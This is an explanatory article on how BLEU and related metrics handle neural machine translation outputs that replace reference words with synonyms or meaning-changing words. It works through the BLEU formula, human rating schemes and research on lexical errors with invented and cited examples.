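# Can BLEU and similar metrics score neural machine translation fairly when it replaces words with synonyms or related words?

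## What these metrics measure, and what would make a score valid

BLEU (Bilingual Evaluation Understudy) scores machine translation without a human judge. It compares a system's output with a reference translation, which is a person's translation of the same source text, and gives a higher score the more words and short runs of words the two share. METEOR, which followed in 2005, works similarly but also gives credit for some synonyms and for other forms of the same word. Both metrics are older than neural machine translation, a term that covers dedicated translation networks and large language models. Researchers still use BLEU, and WMT (2026), the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, lists it among the baselines of its evaluation task, along with spBLEU (BLEU over pieces of words) and chrF (which counts shared runs of characters).

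Neural systems often choose other words than the reference translator did. Sometimes the other word means the same thing, and sometimes it does not and reads just as well. Take an invented example, the German sentence "Der Arzt untersuchte das Kind am Montag", with three English translations:

- The doctor examined the child on Monday. (the reference)
- The physician examined the child on Monday.
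- The dentist examined the child on Monday.

A person who reads German would give the doctor and physician versions the same or nearly the same score. "Physician" is a harmless substitution because it differs from the reference but keeps the meaning of the source. "Dentist" is a harmful substitution because it changes that meaning by sending the child to a different kind of practitioner, so the dentist version deserves a lower score even though its English is flawless. BLEU gives the physician and dentist versions exactly the same score, because each shares six of its seven words with the reference and differs from it in the same position.

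### Why anyone scores translations by formula

Developers use automatic metrics mostly because human raters are slow and cost money. Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive ESA*, timed professional translators who rated English-to-Japanese output, and the fastest arrangement they tried took 53.7 seconds per translated paragraph. At that speed, rating their test set of 97 paragraphs in ten translations each takes over fourteen hours, with one rater per translation and a single language pair. BLEU scores the same translations in seconds, and a developer can run it again after every change to a system.

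*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) describes a statistical trade-off between human ratings and metric scores. An average of *L* human ratings is noisy but unbiased, and its variance shrinks in proportion to 1/*L*. An average of metric scores has very little noise, because a metric can score any number of sentences, but it may be biased, and scoring more sentences doesn't reduce the bias. A metric that deducts points for every harmless synonym will still underrate a system that uses them, even over a million sentences.

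### The reference is one translation among many

Ideally, a reference comes from a professional who translates without looking at any machine output. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, had such references for 14 of their 16 language pairs. BLEU can use several references at once, but Way (2018) points out in *Quality expectations of machine translation* that there is usually only one. Way also objects that no single translation is *the* correct one, and cites a study by de Almeida of translators who corrected machine output. Only about half of their edits to French and Spanish texts fixed language errors or mistranslations. The rest changed things like word choice, order and punctuation. Since professionals so often change machine wording for reasons other than these errors, a difference between a machine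 translation and a professional's reference is presumably also weak evidence of an error.

The reference is also not always the best translation available. When Zouhar's raters saw three translations side by side, they gave an average of 81.3 points out of 100 to the professional human version and 83.2 to the one by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. So a system can lose BLEU points by choosing a better word than the one in the reference.

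For its 2026 task, WMT announced a different kind of reference, either machine output that people have corrected or "pseudo-references" that a program has selected and reviewed. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) describes how the pseudo-references were built. Seven models translated each document, automatic quality estimators scored the candidates against the source, a program picked one, and GPT-5.5 repaired it where needed. Human raters later scored the pseudo-references level with the strongest competing systems in some language pairs and up to 17 points below them in others. In those weaker pairs, a metric based on overlap would reward systems for matching a translation worse than the strongest systems' output.

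### Adequacy, fluency and how people rate them

Adequacy is how far a translation conveys the meaning of the source. Fluency is how natural and grammatical it reads, regardless of what it means. The distinction goes back at least to 1966, when judges for the American ALPAC report rated translations from Russian on separate scales for "fidelity" and "intelligibility". For a long time the two were so closely correlated that the distinction hardly mattered. Way quotes a 1990s textbook as saying that highly intelligible output is normally accurate too, but warns that this does not hold for neural output, which can be a perfect sentence in the target language without being a translation of the source.

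Lavie and colleagues illustrate their task with a case of this kind. The Italian source "Non parliamo italiano" means "We don't speak Italian", but the system translates it as "I don't speak Spanish!" The output is fluent English, and only a reader who has the Italian can see that "I" should be "we" and "Spanish" should be "Italian". BLEU doesn't take the source as an input, so any information its score carries about adequacy must come from the reference.

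In direct assessment, one of several human rating methods, a rater gives each translation a single score from 0 to 100. This is quick and does not need a specialist, but the scores vary widely. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) report in *Error Span Annotation* that it also tends to favour fluency.

Under MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), trained experts mark every error, classify it and grade its severity. Each major error usually scores minus 5 and each minor error minus 1. A changed meaning typically counts as major, so the doctor and physician sentences would get 0 and the dentist sentence minus 5. Kocmi and colleagues say MQM costs up to ten times as much as direct assessment. They also note that a text with two major errors scores minus 10, but the same text pasted in twice scores minus 20, although the translation is no worse.

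Error Span Annotation (ESA) is a compromise between classifying every error and giving only an overall score. Raters mark errors as major or minor without classifying them by type, then choose a score from 0 to 100 with their marks in view. WMT's 2026 task uses a version in which raters see three outputs at once.

How much a wrong word lowers an ESA score depends on the sentence. In one of the annotated examples from Kocmi and colleagues, the English is "I've entered the burrata dimension" and the German uses the verb *eingeben*, which means to enter data. The rater gave that translation 70. Another sentence is about transplanting collards, kale and chard, and its translation scored 17 because the German has "cabbages" for the collards and "lard" for the chard.

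Human judges can rank translation systems fairly reliably even when they disagree a good deal about the scores. In the main Japanese experiment by Zouhar and colleagues, two raters of the same translation differed by 17 to 20 points on average, and a rater who scored the same translation twice differed from their own earlier score by 8 to 14. Kocmi and colleagues had a second team repeat an MQM evaluation of German translations, and that team marked 0.53 errors per segment where WMT's own team had marked 3.37. Yet the two teams agreed on the order of 74 of the 78 possible pairs among 12 systems and a human translation.

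### Three meanings of "BLEU is valid"

Someone who calls BLEU valid could be making any of these claims:

1. Given two versions of one sentence, BLEU gives the better one the higher score.
2. Given two systems and a whole test set, BLEU gives the better system the higher score.
3. The value itself states how adequate a text is, so that a BLEU of 40 means the same thing wherever it turns up, and more adequacy than a BLEU of 30.

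Segment-level scoring evaluates a sentence or paragraph, while system-level scoring evaluates a whole system over a test set. Way observes that BLEU's designers meant it for documents, but developers often use it on single sentences. Way also quotes a Microsoft page that promised customers gains of 5 to 15 BLEU points "on translation quality", as though the points were units of quality.

Evidence for one of these claims does not count towards the others. If two systems use harmless synonyms equally often, BLEU lowers both their scores by about the same amount. The unfair deductions roughly cancel, so the ranking comes out right even though many of the sentence scores are wrong. If one system starts copying the reference translator's favourite phrases, the deductions no longer cancel. A metric's good record at ranking systems with similar wording habits is therefore weak evidence that it can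 rank systems with different habits.

A metric can pick the better translation of every sentence and still rank two systems in the wrong order. Suppose people prefer system A by 2 points on each of three sentences, but prefer system B by 20 points on a fourth because A wrote "dentist" instead of "doctor" there. B is better on average. If the metric favors A by 5 points on each of the first three sentences and B by 5 points on the fourth, it ranks A higher on average.

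A correct ranking doesn't show that the scores themselves are accurate, since adding ten points to every system's score would leave the ranking unchanged. The scores also depend on the reference. If the human translator had written "physician", the "doctor" sentence would have lost points even though its adequacy was the same. The claim that a score's value measures adequacy is by far the most demanding, because a score that did so would also rank both sentences and systems correctly by adequacy.

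### Correlation and pairwise accuracy

Testing a metric against human ratings is called meta-evaluation. *Why We Need Speech to Evaluate Speech Translation* (2026) describes a simple design that can test the claim about single sentences. Each source comes with one correct and one incorrect translation, and the result is the share of pairs in which the correct one scores higher. Ties count as failures, so BLEU fails on the physician and the dentist because it gives both translations the same score.

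For whole systems, the older measure of how well a metric agrees with human raters is correlation. It runs from 1, when metric scores rise in step with human scores, through 0, when the two have no linear relation, to minus 1, when one falls as the other rises. Pairwise accuracy is simpler. It is the share of system pairs for which the metric and the human raters put the same system ahead. The two measures can give very different results, as these invented scores show.

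| System | Human score | Metric score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 82 | 30 |
| B | 81 | 31 |
| C | 80 | 32 |
| D | 30 | 10 |

The correlation is 0.99, but the metric ranks A, B and C in reverse order, and its pairwise accuracy is three out of six, no better than chance. Nearly all of the correlation comes from D, which is clearly bad even without a metric. Shayegh and Kazemi (2026) write in *Mind Which Bird You Favour* that researchers introduced pairwise accuracy because correlation is sensitive to outliers like this. The plain count of pairs is coarse and handles ties poorly, so a later "soft" version compares how statistically certain each preference is.

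Results at one level need not carry over to the other. In the WMT25 evaluation, GPT-4.1 as a judge scored 0.849 at system level against 0.770 for BLEU. At segment level BLEU was ahead, 0.543 to 0.489. (The two levels use different accuracy measures, so only the comparison within a level means anything.)

Shayegh and Kazemi split MQM penalties into adequacy and fluency errors and measure which varies more across the systems being compared. They divide the variance of the adequacy scores by the sum of the adequacy and fluency variances. A ratio near 1 means the systems differ mainly in adequacy, which favors metrics sensitive to adequacy, while a ratio near 0 favors metrics sensitive to fluency. A harmful substitution such as "dentist" typically leaves fluency intact, so a metric could fail to penalize it and still agree closely with MQM when the ratio is near 0. The ratio changes from year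 to year and between language pairs, and nobody knows what it would be for all systems in use.

One way to use BLEU does not depend on any of the three claims. Gao and colleagues have people rate a small sample, use that sample to estimate the metric's error, and correct the metric's results on the rest. The resulting comparison is unbiased even if the metric is biased. The share of human ratings avoided is roughly the square of the correlation between human and metric score differences, averaged over pairs of systems. A squared correlation of 0.4 means about 40% fewer ratings for the same statistical precision.

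### Why "same meaning" is a finding

All of this assumes that somebody knows which substitutions are harmless. A list of synonyms can't determine that, because the same substitution can be right in one sentence and wrong in another. "Physician" was fine for the *Arzt* who examined a child, but it would be wrong for *Doktor* in "Sie ist Doktor der Philosophie", where the word is an academic title. In British usage, which distinguishes physicians from surgeons, it would be doubtful even for an *Arzt* who operated on the child. The burrata sentence has the same problem across languages, because *eingeben* is wrong there but is a good translation of "enter" for a password.

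Two translations can also seem to contradict each other and both be correct. "Sie wohnt im ersten Stock" translates as "She lives on the first floor" in British English and "She lives on the second floor" in American English.

Software that measures word similarity does not solve this problem. "Doctor" and "dentist" are distributionally similar, meaning that they appear in much the same sentences, but this is little evidence that one can replace the other. Comparing the new word with the reference is not enough either, since the reference translator may have made a mistake. Someone has to read the source and judge the replacement in that sentence, preferably more than one person because raters differ so much.

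## How neural systems come to replace words, and when the meaning changes

An early neural system translated "I come from Tunisia" into Japanese as "I'm from Norway". Arthur, Neubig and Nakamura (2016) report this error from their own test output in *Incorporating Discrete Translation Lexicons into Neural Machine Translation*. The same system also turned a question about extramarital affairs into one about soccer. In *Improving Lexical Choice in Neural Machine Translation*, Nguyen and Chiang (2017) describe an Uzbek sentence in which the American scientist Anthony Fauci says that there are still many problems. Their baseline system attributed the remark to "James Chan".

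Earlier statistical systems rarely made this kind of error. They built their output from stored pairs of phrases, so they could only translate a source word as something that had appeared as its translation at least once in the training data, and "Norway" would almost never have appeared as a translation of "Tunisia".

### How "Norway" beats "Tunisia"

A neural system stores each word as a vector, a list of several hundred numbers that one can picture as an arrow. The numbers start out random. During training, the system repeatedly predicts the next word of a human translation, and each time an algorithm adjusts the numbers to make the correct word more probable. "Tunisia" and "Norway" both follow phrases like "I'm from" and "the capital of", so the adjustments tend to point their arrows in similar directions. This helps because what the system learns about one word carries over to words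 with similar vectors, as in Arthur and colleagues' example of "dog" and "cat".

To choose an output word, the system computes a context vector *h* from the source sentence and the words it has produced so far. It then compares *h* with the vector *e* of every word in its vocabulary. The probability of a word is proportional to exp(*h*·*e*), where

*h*·*e* = |*h*| × |*e*| × cos θ.

Here |*h*| and |*e*| are the lengths of the two vectors and θ is the angle between them. The cosine is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, so it measures how well the word fits the context. (Many systems also add a constant for each word.)

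Suppose that |*h*| is 2 and that only two words are in the running.

| Word | Length | Cosine | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tunisia | 1.0 | 0.95 | 1.90 | 39% |
| Norway | 1.3 | 0.90 | 2.34 | 61% |

"Tunisia" fits better, but "Norway" scores higher because its vector is longer. If both vectors had length 1, "Tunisia" would score 1.90 and "Norway" 1.80. Nguyen and Chiang found that vector length generally rises with a word's frequency, except among the most common words, so this kind of error mostly replaces a rare word with a more common one. A longer context vector makes "Norway" even more likely, raising its probability to 71% when |*h*| is 4 instead of 2.

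The actual figures for Fauci are similar. "Fauci" had the higher cosine, 0.154 to 0.144, and the more favorable constant. But the vector for "Chan" was longer, 5.25 to 4.69, so "Chan" scored higher, 13.2 to 12.8. If the only words available had been these two and the third candidate, "Jenner", "Chan" would have had a probability of about 57% and "Fauci" 38%. All three surnames occur in the training data in connection with immunologists. Margaret Chan is a former head of the World Health Organization, and Edward Jenner invented the smallpox vaccine. The "James" presumably appeared because it is more frequent in the data than "Anthony" or "Margaret".

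A wrong word can also lead to errors in the words after it, because the system uses it as context when choosing them. An English sentence in Arthur and colleagues' test asks somebody to put "these fragile things in a safe place". The system replaced "fragile things" with "valuables" and got the rest of the sentence wrong too: "I'd like to safely put out these valuables."

### Why similar contexts don't imply similar meanings

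Distributional similarity is a poor guide to meaning for several kinds of words. Antonyms such as "rose" and "fell" appear in the same newspaper reports about prices, next to the same percentages. Sister terms, which are members of one category, such as "Tuesday" and "Wednesday" or "doctor" and "dentist", also share contexts. Names and numbers are probably the worst, because the rest of the sentence often gives almost no clue to which one belongs there. When translating a Turkish report of a relief conference in Kenya, one of Nguyen and Chiang's two baseline systems placed the conference in Myanmar and the other called it "Afghan". One of them also changed a death toll from 34 to 700.

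When several words fit the context, only the source word shows which is right. Training data has many examples linking a common word to its translation, and that link can override the influence of context. A rare word has few such examples. In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn and Knowles (2017) trained English-to-Spanish systems on increasing shares of a large corpus and had each translate "A Republican strategy to counter the re-election of Obama". The system trained on about 6 million words translated "Republican" as *siria* ("Syrian"), while the one trained on about 12 million translated it correctly.

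### Near-synonyms

Words that appear in the same contexts are not necessarily near-synonyms. Edmonds and Hirst (2002), in *Near-Synonymy and Lexical Choice*, treat "dog" and "cat", the pair for which shared learning is so useful, as merely similar in meaning. Near-synonyms such as "error" and "mistake" have the same core meaning but differ in finer details, which can include denotation (what exactly the word refers to), strength, the attitude expressed, and register (level of formality). Some differ only in the words they usually appear with, so "daunting task" is idiomatic but "daunting job" is not.

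| Difference | Word in the source | Close translation | Near-synonym that shifts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denotation | German *Wald*, for a small area of trees near a town | woods | forest |
| Strength | German *Versehen*, a petty oversight | slip | blunder |
| Attitude | German *schlank*, meant as a compliment | slim | skinny |
| Register | French *gaffe*, an informal word | clanger | faux pas |

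The *schlank* example is invented, and the others draw on dictionaries that Edmonds and Hirst quote.

Using "forest" for a few trees behind a housing estate changes the meaning of the source, because it gives the reader a wrong idea of the place. "Skinny" describes the person's build roughly correctly but turns a compliment into a slight. Inkpen and Hirst (2006) warn in *Building and Using a Lexical Knowledge Base of Near-Synonym Differences* that a wrong word choice in machine translation can convey an unintended attitude. "Faux pas" for *gaffe* arguably changes only the tone, which might matter a good deal in a novel but not in an email.

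Edmonds and Hirst add two points that make any count of harmless substitutions uncertain. First, near-synonyms can often replace each other in a particular sentence with no apparent effect, but nobody can yet say in general when. Second, whether two words mean the same thing depends on how finely their meanings are distinguished. At an absurdly coarse level every word means "thing", and at a fine enough level perhaps no two words mean the same. The count therefore depends partly on how strict the judges are. Some annotation schemes deal with this by separating several kinds of meaning error. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes mistranslation, where the meaning is changed or incorrect, from under-translation, which is too vague and loses nuance, and over-translation, which adds detail that the source doesn't support.

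The reference translator also has to approximate, because no English word means quite the same thing as *Wald*. Edmonds and Hirst say that near-synonymy, rather than exact synonymy, is the norm in translation. If the reference has "forest" and the system writes "woods", both words are approximations, and the system's may be closer.

### Early remedies, and what happened to rare words

Both teams tried to fix errors like the Tunisia one by giving the source word more influence over the output. Arthur and colleagues built a probabilistic dictionary from the training data. At each step, their method selects the relevant dictionary entries using the system's attention weights, which indicate how much the system is drawing on each source word. The method adds 0.001 to each output word's dictionary probability and adds the logarithm of the result to the word's score. In the toy case above, suppose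 the dictionary gives "Tunisia" a probability of 0.9 as the translation and "Norway" 0. The score of "Tunisia" then drops from 1.90 to 1.80, while that of "Norway" falls from 2.34 to minus 4.57, which raises the probability of "Tunisia" to above 99%.

The repaired system translated Tunisia, the affairs and the fragile things correctly. Its BLEU score rose from 20.86 to 23.20 on Wikipedia articles about Kyoto and from 48.31 to 49.74 on travel phrases, though the second gain was only weakly significant. The share of rare words in the references that also appeared in the output rose from 17% to 50% on the travel phrases, but only from 18% to 19% on the harder Kyoto articles. Arthur and colleagues had no human ratings, so nobody knows how many changes of meaning the dictionary prevented.

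Nguyen and Chiang forced the vectors of all output words to have the same length. This replaced "James Chan" with two unknown-word markers. They then added a small network that predicts the output word from the source word alone, and the system produced "Anthony Fauci". In this final system, the context part still scored "Chan" slightly higher than "Fauci", with cosines of 0.546 and 0.522, but the source-word part scored "Fauci" higher by 0.762 to 0.150, which was more than enough to outweigh the difference. Together, the two changes raised BLEU by 1.7 to 6.5 points on eight of nine data sets and made no significant difference on the ninth. These gains don't show how many meanings were corrected, because BLEU also rises when a system replaces a harmless synonym with the reference's own word.

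Early neural systems were bad at rare words. Luong, Sutskever and colleagues (2014), in *Addressing the Rare Word Problem in Neural Machine Translation*, limited their French vocabulary to the 40,000 or 80,000 most frequent words, and the system wrote a placeholder for anything else. A sentence about the "ecotax portico in Pont-de-Buis" had three placeholders in its first six words. Filling the placeholders from a dictionary raised the score by up to 2.8 BLEU points. Even when they were left unfilled, readers could at least see that something was missing.

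Later systems split rare words into shorter pieces, so they could always produce some translation of any word. Koehn and Knowles compared a German-to-English neural system of this type with a statistical system that had the same BLEU score, 34.5. The neural system was right on 60.1% of words that neither had seen in training, compared with 53.2% for the statistical system, and on 52.2% of words seen exactly once, compared with 48.6%. So by 2017 rare words in general were no longer a special weakness of neural translation. Of the 100 unseen words that Koehn and Knowles classified by hand, 40 were names, which a system can often copy.

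When the neural system failed, the failure was harder to see. One German test sentence used the verb *einkesselte* to say that police closed in on a man. The statistical system left the verb in German, while the neural system wrote that police "stabbed him".

Koehn and Knowles counted a word as right only if it also appeared in the reference, so a harmless synonym counted as an error, just like "stabbed". The neural system's real accuracy on unseen words was therefore probably above 60.1%, but it is unknown how many of the words counted as errors were harmless substitutions and how many were harmful.

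### How often the output is fluent and wrong

Koehn and Knowles also saw systems mistranslate whole sentences when trained on one kind of text and given another to translate. A neural system trained on the Koran translated the German film subtitle for "Look around you" as "Take heed of your own souls." A statistical system trained on medical texts gave "Schaue by dich around", which is useless, but no reader would mistake it for a correct translation.

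Martindale, Carpuat and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying Fluently Inadequate Output in Neural and Statistical Machine Translation*, tried to measure how often systems produce fluent translations with the wrong meaning. They built 36 systems, half neural and half statistical, to translate TED talks into English from six languages. A program flagged a translation if its English was fluent according to a language model and its meaning was far from the reference according to both BLEU and a comparison of word vectors. It flagged fewer than 2% of each system's translations, but the share was consistently higher for the neural systems. In one example, the reference was about parents teaching their young, and a neural system translating from Chinese produced "i'm afraid i'm not going to have to go to bed".

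The true rate of such output may be even lower, because in an earlier test of the fluency measure, human raters agreed with only about 61% of its "fluent" labels. But the method was poorly suited to finding single wrong words. Martindale and colleagues set the threshold for bad meaning by pairing reference sentences at random, so a translation was flagged only if it was about as far from its reference as an unrelated sentence. "I'm from Norway" shares most of its words with "I'm from Tunisia", so swapping one for the other would almost certainly have passed. The 2% is therefore a rate for translations that lost the source's meaning altogether, and it is very weak evidence about how often harmful substitutions occur.

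Those systems are all obsolete now. Today's large language models still choose each word, or piece of a word, by comparing a context vector with the vectors of the candidates. But they are trained on far more text, so they are unlikely to mistranslate the name of a country as well known as Tunisia.

Neural systems still get meanings wrong. Tencent's report *Hy-MT3* (2026) compares the company's new translation model with its predecessor, Hy-MT2, on 5,000 samples of real-world text. The share of samples with at least one mistranslation fell from 56.0% with the old model to 31.8% with the new one. Wrong terminology, which Tencent counts separately, fell from 28.3% to 17.9%. Where the Chinese said that 1.4 billion people were moved, Hy-MT2 overstated this as "moved to tears". It also translated a person's name, Xia Yuyu, as "the summer rains".

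Two language models, rather than people, did the counting. In a separate test on 651 pairs of translations, the same two models preferred the version that experts had rated higher in a modest 59.9% of cases, although ten human annotators averaged only 54.7%. For the 5,000 real-world samples, the report gives error shares only for Tencent's own two models. On the same samples, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 92.5 overall and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 92.1, against 91.3 for Hy-MT3, so the OpenAI and Anthropic outputs probably contain some mistranslations too.

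Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026), in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, had professional translators check English-to-Russian output from WMT's 2024 evaluation. The translators spent a median of more than six minutes on each paragraph and found 1.56 errors of meaning and 3.00 errors of form, such as grammar or style, per paragraph. The errors of meaning were more severe, averaging 3.9 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.7 for errors of form. WMT's own raters, who spent about half a minute on each paragraph, had found 0.65 errors of any kind per paragraph.

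The eight versions in these averages include a human translation, the WMT reference. It scored 80.8 out of 100 for accuracy, behind a system called Dubformer at 83.7 and Claude 3.5 at 82.4, but it scored highest for fluency, at 87.1. In 2017, the worry was that neural translations were more fluent than accurate. By 2024, at least in this language pair, the best systems were more accurate than the human reference and slightly less fluent.

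The picture is worse where training data is scarce. *LQM* (2026) reports on six language models that translated between English and seven Arabic dialects.

Annotators labelled 3,673 errors as "mistranslation", 60% of all the errors they marked, but *LQM* notes that they used the label as a catch-all for problems that fitted nowhere else. Under-translation and over-translation together made up about 3%. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) covers two texts by the ancient Greek physician Galen. One is full of drug ingredients, anatomical terms and extremely rare words. In that text, three quarters of the errors concerned terminology and 21.5% of all errors were critical, compared with only 2.9% in the other text. Rare words can therefore still cause serious errors, even if different words now count as rare.

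For some languages, systems still produce whole sentences that don't match the source. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) describes language model output for Dinka and Kanuri, two African languages, that was on the right topic but unrelated to the source sentence. In *LLMs for Low-Resource Dialect Translation Using Context-Aware Prompting* (2025), people checked translations between Bangla and Sylheti by five language models and found invented or inconsistent content in roughly 13% to 17% of the outputs, depending on the prompt.

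These figures don't measure how often substitutions are harmful. A mistranslation can be a misread clause as well as a wrong word, and a long sample is more likely to contain one than a short sentence. Annotators mark only errors, so harmless substitutions aren't counted. The counts therefore can't show what share of a system's departures from the reference is harmful, which one would need to know to judge how often BLEU's deductions are justified.

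Annotators also disagree about which words are wrong. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, compared independent rounds of expert annotation of the same German and English translations. Agreement on mistranslations was 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though an overlap of a single character counted as a match. If two annotators each mark ten mistranslations, they have only three or four in common. Agreement on where the errors were, regardless of type or severity, was higher, at 0.51, so some of the disagreement is about labels. Fluent errors are probably also easy to overlook. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes literal renderings that "read fine" as the most-missed errors, and its LLM judge is instructed to check each word against what the source means in that sentence.

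## What BLEU does when a word is replaced

Kishore Papineni and three colleagues published the BLEU formula in 2002. It is based on counts, so anyone with the reference can work out by hand exactly how it treats a replaced word.

### The formula

Take this ten-word reference, ignoring capitals and the full stop:

The committee asked the old physician to resign last week

BLEU cuts a system's output into n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words, for *n* from 1 to 4. A ten-word output has ten single words, nine pairs, eight runs of three and seven runs of four. For each length, the precision *p*ₙ is the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference. The score is the geometric mean of the four precisions (the fourth root of their product) times a brevity penalty, BP:

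BLEU = BP × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄)^(1/4)

Researchers usually multiply the result by 100, so a perfect match scores 100.

BLEU credits an n-gram at most as many times as it occurs in the reference, a rule known as clipping. If the reference contains "the" twice and the output is "the" repeated ten times, the output's single-word precision is 2/10. Without clipping, it would be 10/10.

The brevity penalty lowers the score of output that is precise only because it leaves words out. If the output has *c* words and the reference *r*, the penalty is 1 when the output is at least as long as the reference, and exp(1 − *r*/*c*) when it is shorter. "The committee asked the old physician to resign" has four perfect precisions but is two words shorter than the reference, so it scores 77.9.

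With several references, BLEU counts an n-gram as a match if any of them contains it, and *r* is the length of the reference closest in length to the output. If a second translator had written "doctor" where the first wrote "physician", either word would get full credit. Extra references help only with synonyms that one of the translators chose.

To score a whole test set, BLEU adds up the matching n-grams of each length across all sentences and divides by the total number of n-grams of that length. It doesn't average the sentence scores.

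### One sentence, several replacements

Suppose a bilingual reader checks the source and confirms that "doctor", "panel" and "quit" keep its meaning here, while "lawyer" and "month" change it.

| Replacement | *p*₁ | *p*₂ | *p*₃ | *p*₄ | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "doctor" for "physician" | 9/10 | 7/9 | 5/8 | 3/7 | 65.8 |
| "lawyer" for "physician" | 9/10 | 7/9 | 5/8 | 3/7 | 65.8 |
| "month" for "week" | 9/10 | 8/9 | 7/8 | 6/7 | 88.0 |
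| "panel" for "committee", "doctor" for "physician" | 8/10 | 5/9 | 3/8 | 1/7 | 39.3 |
| the same two, and "quit" for "resign" | 7/10 | 3/9 | 1/8 | 0/7 | 0 |

BLEU gives the sentence with the harmless substitution "doctor" the same score as the one with the harmful "lawyer". The sentence with "month", which gets the time wrong, scores 22 points higher than the one with "doctor". The last sentence in the table has three harmless substitutions and no errors, but it scores 0 because none of its four-word sequences appears in the reference.

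Replacing a single word lowers the score so much because every n-gram containing that word stops matching. A word in the middle of the sentence belongs to ten n-grams: the word itself, two pairs, three runs of three and four runs of four. The last word belongs to only four. In a ten-word sentence, replacing the first or last word leaves a score of 88.0, the second or ninth 78.3, the third or eighth 70.7, and any of the middle four 65.8. If the software counts the full stop as a word, "month" is no longer at the very end, and the gap between "month" and "doctor" narrows, with scores of 80.7 and 70.2.

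The score also depends on how far apart the replaced words are. Replacing "old physician" with "elderly doctor" changes two neighbouring words, which share some n-grams, and the sentence scores 52.5. Replacing it with "young lawyer" gives the same score. The replacements "panel" and "doctor" are far enough apart that no n-gram contains both, so more n-grams fail to match and the score falls to 39.3. A translation that gets the man's age and profession wrong therefore scores higher than one that gets everything right.

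Some other changes of meaning also lower the BLEU score less than synonyms do. Inserting "not" before "to resign" reverses the committee's request, but the score is 70.2, higher than with "doctor". If "committee" and "physician" trade places, so that the physician asks the committee to resign, the score is 41.5, slightly higher than the 39.3 for "panel" and "doctor" together.

### Why a synonym can't beat a wrong word

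The tie between "doctor" and "lawyer" follows from the formula. If a word in the output doesn't appear in the reference, every n-gram that includes it fails to match, whichever word it is. Replacing it with another absent word changes neither the other n-grams nor the length of the output, so the brevity penalty also stays the same. BLEU therefore gives both outputs the same score, and it can't rank a synonym above an antonym, a wrong name or a typing error when the reference contains none of them.

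This holds only for one-for-one replacements. "Medical man" is two words, so it changes the length of the output. A replacement word can also match if the reference uses it somewhere else. For example, if "committee" and "physician" are swapped, all ten single words still match.

Way gives another example, building on one by Hovy and Ravichandran from 2003. The reference is "The President frequently makes his vacation in Crawford Texas", and a system writes "George Bush often takes a holiday in Crawford Texas". This was a good translation in 2003, when Bush was President. BLEU matches only "in Crawford Texas" and the full stop, and gives it a score of 26.3. The score is the same when Way replaces "Bush" with "rhododendron", a kind of bush, and for Hovy and Ravichandran's scrambled version, which begins "holiday often Bush a takes George".

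Way concedes that the rhododendron example is somewhat artificial. But "George Clinton" would also score 26.3, and it is much closer to the errors neural systems have made, such as writing "James Chan" for Anthony Fauci.

BLEU also gives every word the same weight. Writing "an old physician" instead of "the old physician" lowers the score exactly as much as replacing "physician" with "lawyer", because the article is also one of the four middle words.

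The result doesn't apply to chrF, which counts shared runs of characters, but chrF gives credit for similar spelling rather than similar meaning. If the reference has "physician", chrF would score "physicist" above "doctor". BLEU over pieces of words can have the same problem if "physician" and "physicist" share a piece.

### How many translations share a score

Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn (2006), in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*, counted how many different outputs get the same score. Their example is an ungrammatical Arabic-to-English translation from a 2005 evaluation by NIST, the American standards institute. It reads, "Appeared calm when he was taken to the American plane ..." Counting punctuation, it has 18 words, and 15 of them match at least one of four references. The exceptions are "when", "taken" and the second comma, which has no match because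 no reference has two commas.

Ten pairs of neighbouring words in the 18-word output match. Keeping each matching pair together divides the output into 18 − 10 = 8 blocks, such as "he was" and "to the American plane". Rearranging these blocks preserves every matching n-gram. There are 8! = 40,320 possible orders, including one that begins "which will he was, when taken". In general, an output of *k* words with *b* matching pairs has (*k* − *b*)! orders that score at least as well, since rearranging the blocks can add matches but not remove them. Some sentences in the same evaluation had more than 10⁷³ such orders.

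That count covers only reorderings of the same words. Callison-Burch and colleagues add that "when" and "taken" don't contribute to the score, so they could be replaced with "black" and "helicopters" without changing it. With a 50,000-word vocabulary, those two positions alone allow about 2.5 billion outputs with the same score. Having four references doesn't prevent this. It also lets an output translate the same Arabic word twice, as "carry" and "take", and get credit for both because they occur in different references.

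The number of reorderings falls quickly as translations get closer to the reference. The "doctor" sentence has ten words and seven matching pairs, so it splits into three blocks, which can be arranged in only six orders. Neural systems also rarely scramble a sentence, so reordering is now mostly a theoretical problem.

Substitution is still a practical problem. Almost any of the 50,000 words could replace "doctor" without changing the score, and many, such as "dentist", "minister" or "coach", would make a fluent sentence. Callison-Burch and colleagues argue that human judges are unlikely to find so many variants with the same score equally good, which seems hard to dispute for substitution.

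### Smoothing a single sentence

The zero for "panel", "doctor" and "quit" is a problem only when BLEU scores sentences one at a time. In a test set, other sentences supply the missing four-word matches. If a test set consisted of this sentence and one that matched its reference perfectly, the pooled precisions for runs of one to four words would be 17/20, 12/18, 9/16 and 7/14, for a BLEU of 63.2.

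For single sentences, researchers use smoothing, which replaces a count of zero with something small. Chen and Cherry (2014), in *A Systematic Comparison of Smoothing Techniques for Sentence-Level BLEU*, tested seven methods. Three of the simpler ones give quite different results for the sentence with three harmless substitutions:

| Method | BLEU |
|---|---|
| No smoothing | 0 |
| Count 0.1 matches instead of 0 | 14.3 |
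| Count 1/2 for the first length without a match, 1/4 for the next, and so on | 21.4 |
| Add 1 to the matches and to the total, for pairs and longer runs | 29.7 |

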